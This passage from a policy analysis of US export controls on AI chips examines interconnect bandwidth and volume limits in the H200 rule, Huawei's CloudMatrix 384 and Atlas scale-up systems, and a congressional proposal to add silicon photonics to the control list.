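The seller must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not cap it. The laboratory checks that the measured bandwidth is no higher than the figure in the application. A chip measured at 1,500 GB/s would fail the test if Nvidia had reported 1,000 GB/s, but pass if it had reported 1,500. Mayer Brown likewise lists interconnect bandwidth as a figure that applicants must provide, not as a performance limit.

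BIS can still take input-output bandwidth into account, because case-by-case review allows officials to refuse a chip they consider too well connected, but sellers do not know in advance how much would be too much. By 2026, BIS was prepared to consider licence applications for chips with any amount of bandwidth. Nine months earlier, Intel had been telling customers that 1,100 GB/s was enough to require a licence.

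The rule's definition of interconnect bandwidth counts data in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, but excludes traffic to other chips in the same package. If a chip reaches memory elsewhere through its interconnect, that bandwidth does not count towards the 6,500 GB/s memory limit, as long as the seller includes it in the interconnect figure. A chip with 6,000 GB/s of bandwidth to its own memory and 2,000 GB/s to shared memory in the same rack would have 8,000 GB/s in total, but only the first 6,000 would count towards the limit. Shared memory is slower to respond, so it can't fully replace memory beside the processor, but a chip designed for China could use it to exceed 6,500 GB/s in total.

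The volume cap restricts how many chips a company can send to China in total, but it does not limit the size of a cluster either, so one buyer could connect a large share of them. A government worried mainly about very large training runs might instead have restricted total sales less and strictly limited how many chips could work together.

### Reasons and objections

The government presented the H200 rule as a way to manage risk without a general ban. Mayer Brown describes the rule as a case-by-case review that avoids blocking lower-risk sales, and quotes President Trump's condition that exports must "allow for continued strong national security". Officials had given a commercial reason for reversing the H20 decision, arguing that if Chinese developers kept using American chips and software, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its products.

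Critics called the rule incoherent and unenforceable. Comparing it with the supercomputer rule supports the charge of incoherence. The government restricted the H20 in 2025 because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H200 is far more powerful, but the 2025 text of the supercomputer rule does not cover it, because it is a 3A090 chip and the rule covers chips with lighter controls. The certifications for the H200 exclude military and weapons uses but not supercomputers. BIS can consider supercomputer use when it reviews an application, but the seller does not have to promise anything about it.

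The volume cap is also hard to connect with a security purpose, because it rises when American customers buy more chips, even if the risk from China's military has not changed. Its defenders could argue that it preserves an American lead, since China can never receive more than half as much of a given product as American customers do. But that assumes relative computing power matters more than the absolute amount, which isn't the case for a military project that needs one cluster of a certain size.

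Some of the rule's conditions are easier to enforce than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and BIS can check sales figures against American companies' records. It is much harder to check how the chips are used in Chinese data centres. A cloud company must not give military users remote access to the chips or pass trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission. But weights, the model's parameters, are ordinary computer files that a company can copy without anything crossing a border that American officials can see. Congress planned to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce its rules on advanced chips, according to Mayer Brown, but the money alone would not give its officials access to Chinese data centres.

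A complete ban also has an enforcement problem, because BIS gets no customer information from smugglers. The H200 rule gives BIS some information about legal buyers, and BIS can refuse the next licence if a company misuses the last one. The strength of that threat depends on whether Chinese companies want to keep buying. Mayer Brown reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. These restrictions also weakened the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

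Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that private Chinese companies were buying American chips to benefit China's military. His AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license sales of advanced AI chips to China. The bill covers goods under 3A090 and 4A090, the corresponding entry for computers, along with equivalent products. It would not normally cover a switch classified under 5A991.

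### Chinese companies and data centres abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without bringing them into China, either through a subsidiary abroad or by renting computing power from a foreign data centre. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A separate paragraph of the supercomputer regulation already applies to these companies, based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It covers certain AI chips, products that contain them, and high-bandwidth memory, but not 5A991 items such as ordinary switches. Guidance cannot add goods to a regulation, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, for example, still does not need a licence under that paragraph to buy such a switch.

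The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, reports that a BIS interim final rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. On that description, the requirement applies to the chips and does not cover a separate switch or transceiver for the same data centre.

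Leaving out networking hardware matters little in these overseas data centres, which mostly run on American chips, because an operator who cannot get the chips has no use for the switches. It matters more inside China, where a company can use imported switches to connect Huawei-designed chips, which BIS does not license.

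## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and larger systems

Huawei connects its AI chips with switches and a link protocol it designed itself. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, explained in a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that Huawei concentrates on connecting more chips because it cannot use the most advanced chip-making processes.

Huawei's best-documented system is CloudMatrix 384, which it began delivering in March 2025. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judge that Huawei was a generation behind Nvidia in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up networking. The system is therefore a good test of whether good networking can make up for weaker chips.

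### One network for 384 chips

CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips, and the other four hold only switches. All 384 chips and 192 CPUs share one scale-up network. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips this way.

Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers of switches. Each machine contains seven first-layer switch chips, each belonging to a separate section of the network. Each chip has one link to each of its section's 16 second-layer switch chips, which are in the switch racks. Data sent between machines therefore passes through three switch chips: one in the sending machine, one in the switch racks and one in the receiving machine.

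A second-layer switch chip has 48 ports, one for each machine, so this design cannot grow beyond 384 AI chips. A larger system would need switch chips with more ports, or a third layer. The first layer has 336 switch chips and the second has 112, so the system contains more switch chips than AI chips.

Zuo and colleagues report that in the CloudMatrix 384, bandwidth between machines is less than 3 per cent lower than bandwidth within a machine, and that sending data between machines adds less than a microsecond of delay. In an ordinary H100 cluster, a chip's one-way bandwidth falls from 450 GB/s to 50 GB/s when data leaves the machine.

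Xu put the next chip's interconnect bandwidth at 2,000 GB/s, 2.5 times that of the 910C, which implies about 800 GB/s for the older chip. The number of optical transceivers gives a similar figure. Patel and colleagues count 14 per chip in the scale-up network, each running at 400 Gb/s. Half are at the machines' end of the fibres, so each chip has seven, which carry 350 GB/s in each direction, or 700 GB/s in total. Xu's figure evidently counts both directions too. On the same basis, a Blackwell chip has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, more than twice the 910C's, but it can communicate at that speed with only 71 other chips.

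The CloudMatrix 384 needs 6,912 transceivers, including 1,536 for the scale-out network. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it could not get better chips.

### More computing power, much more electricity

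The usual comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips.

| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 against 72, or 5.3 times as many |
| Rated computing power, 16-bit numbers | 300 against 180 petaflops, or 1.7 times as much |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times as much |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times as much |
| Power draw | 4.1 times as much |
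| Computing power per watt | 0.41 times as much |

TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives both figures for computing power, and the ratios for memory and power use are estimates by Patel and colleagues. These ratings and estimates do not show how the two systems would perform on the same job.

The Huawei system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack and has 1.67 times the computing power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of computation when both run at their rated speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a ratio of 2.3, from an earlier version of the same analysis.

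The optical links probably account for only a small part of the difference. At Kohli and Teissier's figure of 13.5 picojoules per bit, the scale-up network's fibre links would use about 29 kilowatts at full load. The whole system uses about 500 kilowatts, according to besthub.dev, a website that summarises the analysis by Patel and colleagues. At Nvidia's efficiency, the same computing power would take about 200 kilowatts, so the optics explain roughly a tenth of the extra 300. The switch chips must account for some of the rest, but most of it is presumably due to the AI chips.

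Patel and colleagues argue that electricity is not a serious constraint in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. The number of chips limits Huawei more. An Ascend 910C has about 0.78 petaflops and a Blackwell chip 2.5, so Huawei needs more than three 910Cs to replace one Blackwell, however good the network is.

### What Huawei measured

Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and architecture as V3. They used 256 of the 384 chips, with 96 processing prompts and 160 generating answers. They compared the results with published speeds for Nvidia's H100 and H800, not with Blackwell. SGLang, in the table, is open-source software for running language models.

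| System | Prompt tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher prompt speed of 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the model's experts. The system guesses one extra token at each step, and the output speed also assumes that 70 per cent of these guesses are correct. The engineers ran the model with 8-bit whole numbers, which hardly affected its answers. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it scored 90.8 per cent, compared with 91.1 for DeepSeek's own service.

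On both tasks, an Ascend chip was about 10 per cent slower than an H100 running SGLang. The Ascend's rated speed on 8-bit numbers is 24 per cent lower, so Huawei got more out of each unit of rated computing power. In like-for-like benchmark comparisons, some of them using the projected speeds, this advantage ranges from 10 to 19 per cent. The network may explain much of it, but so may Huawei's software. DeepSeek's H800 benchmark beat the H100 result with slower links, which shows how much software matters. Generating output also depends heavily on memory, so speed per unit of rated computing power is a doubtful measure of the network's value.

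Even if the network accounts for the entire gain of 10 to 19 per cent, that gain is small compared with the threefold gap between an Ascend and a Blackwell chip.

Other measurements show the network's effect more directly. With 256 participants, Huawei's network collected results from the model's experts at 103 GB/s per participant, compared with 40 GB/s for H800s linked by InfiniBand. It sent tokens to the experts at only 54 GB/s, compared with 39 GB/s for the H800s. Each Huawei participant was one of the two dies in an Ascend chip, with a rated one-way bandwidth of about 200 GB/s, so the software used between a quarter and a half of the links' capacity. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge a bottleneck at large scale.

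One test of the CloudMatrix 384 changed the network but not the chips. When a new prompt repeats part of an earlier one, the system can fetch a stored record instead of processing that part again. Fetching these records over the scale-up network, rather than the slower network that serves the rest of the data centre, raised prompt-processing speed by up to 52 per cent.

Clever scheduling also helps less on a fast network. DeepSeek hid slow communication by running two batches side by side. The same method raised CloudMatrix's output speed by 6 to 9 per cent, whereas SGLang's developers had reported a 35 per cent gain on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter waits on Huawei's network. A team with slower links can therefore use software to recover some of the speed Huawei gained from its hardware.

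All of these tests involved running a finished model. The paper does not report any training speeds.

### The Atlas 950

Huawei sells the hardware behind CloudMatrix 384 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. "SuperPoD" is its name for a large scale-up system. In September 2025, Xu announced a successor, the Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. It is rated at 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers.

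Xu claimed it had 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 system. The NVL144 has 72 chip packages, each containing two dies that Nvidia was then counting separately. By Huawei's own figures, one of those packages has the computing power of about 17 Ascend 950DTs. A Blackwell chip has that of about three 910Cs, so the network has to make up for a much larger gap than before.

Xu also predicted that the Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so the predicted gain comes entirely from connecting more of them.

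A Chinese trade-press article, 陶 (2026), *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, describes the first public display of a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in Shanghai in July 2026. The machine had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum. Electrical links connected the chips within each cabinet, and optical links and optical switches connected the cabinets. According to 杨 (2026), *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a Chinese account of Huawei's annual keynote, the company said in September that Atlas 950 systems were in commercial use and that it had deployed more than 1,000 of the older 384-chip systems, up from about 300 a year earlier. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

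These reports do not give the size of customers' systems. Limited memory supply makes it unlikely that many are full-size. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 Ascend 950DTs for 2026, including those with smuggled memory, would be enough for 39 full-size systems. Xu had also announced a cluster of 64 such systems, with more than 520,000 chips, for the end of 2026. At the estimated 2026 rate, producing the chips for one cluster would take over a year and a half.

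The published performance figures for the Atlas 950 still come from Huawei. The company says, for example, that its cloud service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. An outside laboratory would have to run a known model on the system to show how much of its rated speed customers get.

Huawei's strongest claim for large scale-up systems rests on a simulation of two clusters of 100,000 chips, one built from systems of about 4,000 chips and the other from ordinary eight-chip machines. In the simulation, the first cluster used 2.75 times as much of its rated computing power as the second. Huawei also said that communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in ordinary clusters. Eliminating a 40 per cent share would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For communication alone to explain a gain of 2.75 times, it would have to take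 at least 64 per cent of training time. The simulation must therefore have included an unusually heavy network load or other improvements.

### The Atlas 960

In 2025 Huawei planned an Atlas 960 system with 15,488 chips for the end of 2027. The version it presented in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, has 4,096 chips. It matches the 8 exaflops of a full Atlas 950 because each chip is twice as fast. The first of the new chips is due in early 2027.

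The Atlas 960E also replaces pluggable transceivers with near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board close to the chip's package rather than inside it. Huawei (2026) states that 5,500 of these units do the work of 48,000 pluggable modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but the higher number fits the units' rated capacity better. If the system works as described, Huawei will have eliminated much of the extra power that a large optical network uses, but not the extra power that less efficient AI chips use.

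### Where the parts come from

Huawei designs the switch chips. It says it has developed 11 chips for computing, interconnect, storage and management around its link protocol, UnifiedBus. It has not said which factory makes the switch chips or what process the factory uses.

Chips designed in China have not always been made there. Patel and colleagues report that every Ascend 910B and 910C that investigators had examined by April 2025 contained dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million of these dies through another company, despite the US restrictions. The switch chips could also have been made abroad and obtained through an intermediary, or they could come from a Chinese factory.

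Huawei sells optical modules under its own brand, StarryLink, including 800 Gb/s models that it exhibited in March 2026 alongside its data-centre switches. Other Chinese companies supply a large share of the world's transceivers, so Huawei can probably buy finished modules in China. CloudMatrix 384 uses linear pluggable optics, a simpler type of module that leaves out the signal-processing chip found in most fast modules. This also reduces Huawei's dependence on the American companies that lead the market for those chips.

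Less is known about the lasers. Huawei has not named the manufacturer of the light source built into the near-packaged units. *Huawei Hubble builds China's InP optical chip stack* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei's investment arm has backed Chinese makers of lasers, optical components and transmission chips since 2019. These investments do not prove that Huawei uses the companies' products, or that the companies can make enough of them.

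### Two conclusions for export policy

One conclusion from CloudMatrix 384 is that governments should control networking as well as chips. A fast network lets Huawei combine chips a third as fast as Nvidia's into a system with more rated computing power than Nvidia's rack. On this view, a government that restricts only chips lets China use networking to get more out of every chip it has. *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports that Xu has described linked systems as the core of Huawei's AI strategy.

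The opposite conclusion is that a control would do little because China already makes enough network equipment. Huawei began work on UnifiedBus in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. American sellers therefore already need a licence to send it a switch, so a new control would add little. Huawei has also published the UnifiedBus specification so that other companies can build compatible products. Patel and colleagues count networking among China's strengths. They want to close gaps in the controls on memory, chip production, and the equipment and materials that factories need.

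Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that analysts generally consider Nvidia's H200 better than Ascend chips at networking across a cluster, though the gap narrows in well-tuned Chinese systems. This may be compatible with the praise for CloudMatrix, which concerns the scale-up network. But if the analysts are right, China can still gain from foreign equipment.

The most useful missing fact is where Huawei's switch chips are made. If they come from the same advanced production lines as Ascend processors, the 448 in each CloudMatrix take up capacity that could have made AI chips, and the existing controls on chip-making equipment already limit Huawei's networks. If an older process is good enough, China can make them in large numbers without foreign help. The source of the parts also matters for optical modules. China exports finished modules, so a control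 on those would achieve little, but a control on an imported laser or driver chip could work if China has no substitute.

It also matters whether other Chinese companies can get equally good equipment, and Huawei's success is little evidence that they can. A cloud company that wants to connect H200s, or chips from a smaller Chinese designer, and has to buy its switches on the open market depends on the quality and supply of commercial Chinese switch chips.

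Finally, someone would have to measure how much the network adds to the chips' performance. Memory currently limits how many chips Huawei can make, so a network control could reduce China's computing power only by making each chip less useful. Independent testers could train the same model on the same Ascend chips, once over UnifiedBus and once over ordinary Ethernet. If UnifiedBus made training 10 per cent faster, denying such equipment would have little effect. If the gain came close to Huawei's simulated 2.75 times, losing the network would reduce China's computing power as much as losing almost two thirds of its chips.

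## The proposal to put silicon photonics on the US control list

Huawei's 384-chip system uses nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, and Chinese companies make a large share of the world's supply. Many transceivers use silicon photonics. In October 2024, two members of the US Congress asked the Commerce Department to consider adding silicon photonics to the control list. However, they were mainly concerned about its use in computers that calculate with light, rather than in transceivers.

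### The letter and Commerce's reply

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 27 October 2024. In the letter, the House Select Committee on China (2024) leaders asked her to consider investigating leading Chinese photonics companies and amending the control list so that it explicitly includes silicon photonics equipment and products. Their argument has four steps:

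1. Electronic chips are approaching the limit of how small their features can be. Photonic chips could be 1,000 times as fast, which would make the chip rules of October 2022 moot.
2. China's leaders have made photonics a priority, and state-owned companies and state-backed institutes are beginning to invest billions of dollars in it.
3. The technology has military uses, and buyers could easily divert it to them.
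4. The control list barely covers it. Some equipment probably falls under 6A005, the entry for lasers, but photonic chips and chips that combine photonics with electronics probably fall outside every entry.

The lawmakers asked for a briefing by 1 December 2024. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Restricting Export of Photonic Semiconductor Tech to China*. Commerce does not seem to have given a fuller answer in public.

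BIS announced its control on high-bandwidth memory the day after that deadline. No later rule appears to have added silicon photonics to the list. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November chip rule, describes measures on foreign data centres, chip factories and sales to five more countries, but none on photonics. Commerce was also slow to restrict Chinese companies of any kind. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had criticised the department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

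Congress has since paid more attention to what Americans buy. On 25 September 2026, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026).

### The 1,000-fold claim

The letter attributes the figure of 1,000 to "some experts" and cites the Jamestown Foundation's *Illuminating the Future*, an article on Chinese photonic chips. Jamestown's source is an item on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed Chinese think tank, made a similar claim in March 2023. *Controlling Light*, a January 2024 CSIS study that the letter also cites, translates Chen as saying that photonic chips calculate faster and have a larger information capacity, "more than 1,000 times higher" than current chips. It is unclear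 whether the number applies to speed, capacity or both.

The claim only makes sense for optical computing, which uses light to do arithmetic. Optical interconnect moves data between chips that compute electronically. AI data centres already use optical interconnect, and Tom's Hardware describes suppliers moving from 800 Gb/s modules to 1,600 Gb/s. Nellis described the same use in Reuters' story about the letter.

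Better links cannot make a system 1,000 times as fast, because the chips would still take as long to do their calculations. Optical links also would not make the export controls on chips irrelevant, because China would still need AI chips for the links to connect.

CSIS says optical links could weaken the rules because, where moving data is the bottleneck, older chips that have them could outperform newer chips that don't. Its example is Hummingbird, a Lightelligence product that uses light to connect electronics made on a 28-nanometre process, which is well within China's abilities. The company claimed better results than its competitors on certain tasks but did not publish the measurements. CloudMatrix is a better-documented case, though it needs far more chips and electricity than Nvidia's rack.

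### Computing with light

In one simple kind of optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents a number. The beam passes through a component that transmits a set fraction of the light, which multiplies the number by that fraction. When several beams reach the same detector, their brightness adds up. For example, if beams of 0.8 and 0.5 pass through components that transmit fractions of 0.5 and 0.2, the detector measures 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5. A large grid of these components can do many multiplications at once, in the time light takes to cross the chip.

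This suits AI because neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications and additions. CSIS says they make up over 90 per cent of the operations in running a model. If they also took 90 per cent of the time, a processor that did them instantly would make the whole job only ten times as fast, because the other tenth would take as long as before. To make the job 1,000 times as fast, the processor would have to use light for at least 99.9 per cent of the work, measured by time.

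Memory limits the gain further. A chip that generates text for a single user spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Even if arithmetic were instant, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, would save less than 1 per cent of the time. Instant arithmetic would help more when the chip serves many users at once, but the optical processor would then have to convert far more data into light and back.

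Researchers have reported very high speeds on narrow tasks. CSIS cites a Tsinghua University chip, ACCEL, whose developers claim it is 3,000 times as fast as a leading graphics processor at some computer-vision work. Lightelligence advertised its PACE system as 25 to 100 times as fast as Nvidia's best chip in certain applications. Jamestown describes a Hong Kong chip that is 1,000 times as fast as electronic processors at processing analogue signals, a different task from running a language model. CSIS concluded in 2024 that optical computing was "possibly years, if not decades away".

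Progress since then has mostly been in research facilities. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University's photonics centre completed a production line in June 2025 for chips made of thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that can switch light very quickly. The line can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar European lines, but it is still a research line. In 2026 a new Shanghai laboratory began work on bringing optical computing closer to industrial use, according to All About Industries' *China accelerates the chip race with new advancements in photonics*. China therefore does not yet have an optical substitute for the Nvidia chips that the 2022 rules restrict, though a breakthrough could come with little warning.

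### Old production lines

The letter's argument about manufacturing is better supported. Data-centre optics commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, which shrinks to about 375 nanometres inside silicon. The channels that guide the light have to be roughly that wide or wider, so photonic chips gain little from the machines that print the smallest transistors. CSIS reports that the American company Lightmatter makes its photonics on a 90-nanometre process, and that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC reportedly made ACCEL on a 180-nanometre process, which is decades old. American restrictions on chip-making tools target processes below 14 to 16 nanometres.

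Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cite Sui Jun, president of the Beijing company SinTone, who said that its photonic chips need only materials and equipment already found in China. They present this as a reason for concern, but it is also the best reason to doubt that an export control would work, because the United States has less to withhold if China can already make the chips.

Sui had a product to promote, and CSIS found the status of SinTone's production line unclear. Photonic chips need electronic chips to control them and handle their data. Lightmatter used 12-nanometre electronics for this, so the existing restrictions may still limit what China can build around a photonic chip. CSIS also warns that export controls could lead China to put more resources into alternatives such as photonics, and a new control could add to that incentive.

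### China's investment and the military case

China is spending heavily on photonics. Wccftech's *China Claims A Breakthrough In Silicon Photonics As It Tries To Circumvent* reports that the state-funded JFS Laboratory in Wuhan started in 2021 with 8.2 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Nellis reports that Guangdong province had joined a series of public funding programmes shortly before the letter.

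Some of the letter's evidence is weaker than it looks. It quotes Xi Jinping as calling silicon photonics an industry in which China could achieve breakthroughs before others, but according to Jamestown, Xi was talking about the "photonic-electronic industry", a much wider field. China's five-year plan does mention photonics, but in a list of fields for national laboratories that also includes quantum information, network communications and AI.

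The military evidence also concerns a different technology. The letter cites researchers at the Nanjing Electronic Devices Institute on the military potential of photonics. Jamestown's account of their 2019 article shows that it was about microwave photonics, which uses light to carry and process analogue radio signals, for instance in radar. AI clusters can serve military purposes too, but the article is not evidence about data-centre transceivers.

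The institute and Huawei, the letter's other example, are already on the Entity List. A new entry on the control list would mainly affect Chinese buyers that BIS has not listed.

### What the control list already covers

The US control list contains several references to photonics equipment or products, some of which name optical devices, although Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that it "potentially does not include any reference to" them. The entries below come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, which the United States has committed to apply, and the wording follows the British *Dual-Use List*. An optical circuit switch, in the third column, redirects light from one fibre to another without converting it into an electrical signal.

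| Entry | Transceiver | Optical circuit switch | Co-packaged optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A005.d.1.a: single-mode laser diodes above 2 watts, or above 0.5 watts at wavelengths over 1,570 nm | No | No | No |
| 3A001.i: fast modulators for analogue signals | No | No | No |
| 3A001.a.6: optical chips for signal processing, with a laser, a light detector and waveguides | Probably not | No | Probably not |
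| 5E001.c.3: know-how for optical switching in under 1 millisecond | No | Know-how only, if the switch is fast enough | No |
| 4A004.c: optical computers | No | No | No |

A laser in a data-centre module typically emits tens of milliwatts, far below the 2-watt limit that applies at 1,310 nanometres. The telecommunications chapter refers readers to 6A005 for lasers specially designed for telecommunications equipment. A note in 6A005 gives a semiconductor laser specially designed for other equipment the same control status as that equipment, so if a government put transceivers on the list, lasers specially designed for them would be covered too.

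Modulators, which vary a beam of light to put data on it, come much closer to the limits. Entry 3A001.i covers those that work at 20 GHz or more, lose no more than half the light and need only a low voltage. A 200 Gb/s lane typically sends 100 billion two-bit symbols a second, which requires a modulator that works at around 50 GHz. The best data-centre modulators could meet the other limits too, but the entry does not cover them because it applies only to devices "designed for analogue signals", and data-centre links are digital.

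That restriction was deliberate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) added the entry to the American list to cover parts that carry radio signals over fibre to and from antennas. The bureau expected the entry to add only ten licence applications a year. The list thus already covers some of the parts needed for the military use that the letter describes.

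Entry 3A001.a.6 is the clearest evidence against the claim that the list ignores photonic chips, because it names "optical integrated circuits". But the entry covers circuits for "signal processing", which in export rules means work such as filtering or correlating signals, while a transceiver mainly converts data between electricity and light. The entry also requires an internal laser, which many designs would lack because they keep the laser on a separate chip or outside the package.

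Entry 5E001.c.3 applies to the information needed to develop or produce a fast optical switch, not to the switch itself. Many optical circuit switches steer light with tiny moving mirrors that take milliseconds to switch, so the entry doesn't cover the information needed to make them. A switch built on a photonic chip can switch in microseconds, so an American company would need to check this entry before sending its design to China.

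Entry 4A004.c defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and has logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". Most current designs convert light back into electrical signals between calculations, so they would probably not qualify, and the lawmakers were probably right that hybrid chips fall outside this entry. Older entries for "neural network integrated circuits" and neural computers might apply, but governments have written separate rules for AI chips, which suggests that they do not read those entries that broadly.

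The British control on AI chips has a related gap. It counts only the performance of "digital processing units", so it omits optical processors that calculate with levels of brightness, which are analogue. A government could close this gap by including optical operations in a chip's total processing performance, without controlling data-centre transceivers.

Ordinary transceivers are on the American list, but only under the lightly controlled entry 5A991, which includes telecommunications equipment that uses a laser with a wavelength above 1,000 nanometres. Britain copied that description, along with the American numbering, into *Critical-industry goods and critical-industry technology* (2024), a schedule to its sanctions on Russia. So a government can easily write a rule that covers most optical equipment if it is willing to cut off nearly all the trade.

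### The problem of definition

A control aimed at AI clusters would have to be much narrower. The term "silicon photonics" does not help narrow it, because it describes how a part is made. Two 800 Gb/s transceivers can perform identically even if one has silicon modulators and the other uses a different material. If only the silicon one needed a licence, Chinese buyers would order the other.

Wavelength does not separate the uses either. Some existing controls on software and equipment for developing telecommunications products start at 1,750 nanometres. They cover neither long-distance telephone networks nor most data-centre links, which use wavelengths between about 1,260 and 1,625 nanometres. Lowering the limit to 1,000 nanometres would cover both, along with many sensors.

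A limit on speed would be better, but telephone and internet companies also buy 800 Gb/s modules. The limit would also need frequent revision. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) raised the power limit for one type of laser from 50 to 80 watts, citing the industrial uses of green lasers. Optical modules are changing faster than those lasers, so a limit that covers only the fastest modules one year could cover ordinary ones a few years later.

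Co-packaged optics might be easier to define, because they sit in the same package as a processor or switch chip. BIS could limit the bandwidth per millimetre of the package's edge, much as it limits the bandwidth density of memory. Telephone networks mostly need long links, while AI clusters need many links in a small space, so the threshold could exclude most telephone equipment. It would still cover switches for ordinary cloud data centres. Pluggable transceivers, which can carry the same data but use more electricity, would remain available.

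### Parts, software, tools and know-how

Finished transceivers are the easiest things for customs officers to find but the least useful to control, because China already exports them. According to a footnote in the letter, Innolight, a Chinese company, leads the world in optical modules, and Google invested in it in 2014. Controls on individual lasers or signal-processing chips make more sense if Chinese manufacturers cannot replace them.

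Design software is harder to replace quickly. Engineers use it with a process design kit, the factory's library of tested components and rules for a particular production line. Entry 3E505 on Britain's control list is a model for controlling these kits. It covers know-how for making an advanced type of transistor, and exempts design kits unless they contain libraries for certain controlled chips. A photonics version could cover kits with designs for very fast modulators and exempt basic ones. But software is easy to copy, and a Chinese factory can write its own kit.

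Chipmaking tools are a poor target because photonic chips can be made on old equipment. China already has many 90- and 180-nanometre lines, and banning tools for them would also hurt companies that make chips for cars and household appliances. Specialised machines for attaching lasers to silicon or aligning fibres would be a narrower target, provided that only a few companies outside China make them.

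The list's only existing controls on optical networking cover know-how. 5E001 covers know-how for fast optical switching and for equipment that sends several colours of light through one fibre, with the colours less than 100 GHz apart. A common data-centre format falls outside this control because it spaces its colours 20 nanometres apart, or roughly 3,500 GHz. The control applies to denser systems, which long-distance networks often use. BIS could add know-how for co-packaged optics, which companies are only now learning to mass-produce.

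Much of the knowledge is already public or shared, which weakens the proposal. Jamestown reports that Harvard, Nokia Bell Labs and Chinese researchers collaborated on thin-film lithium niobate in 2018, and according to the letter, an American national laboratory and the Harbin Institute of Technology conducted joint photonics research in 2013. US export rules do not restrict published research. A control could still protect unpublished production methods, such as how to attach thousands of fibres without ruining the package, which may be more useful to a manufacturer than another scientific paper.

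Of these options, a general entry for silicon photonics looks less promising than controls on unpublished know-how and on parts that China cannot yet make. An early control would also avoid the delay that let Chinese companies stockpile memory. But BIS would first have to identify that know-how and those parts. The lawmakers themselves asked Commerce what the American photonics industry looked like and what expertise the department would need to assess the technology.

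### Britain, the Netherlands and Japan

The nearest British equivalent is the national control on quantum computers, entry 4A506. It covers photonic chips that hold quantum bits, and the links between them, if they are specially designed for a quantum computer that exceeds the entry's limits. The entry would not cover the optical parts of an AI data centre.

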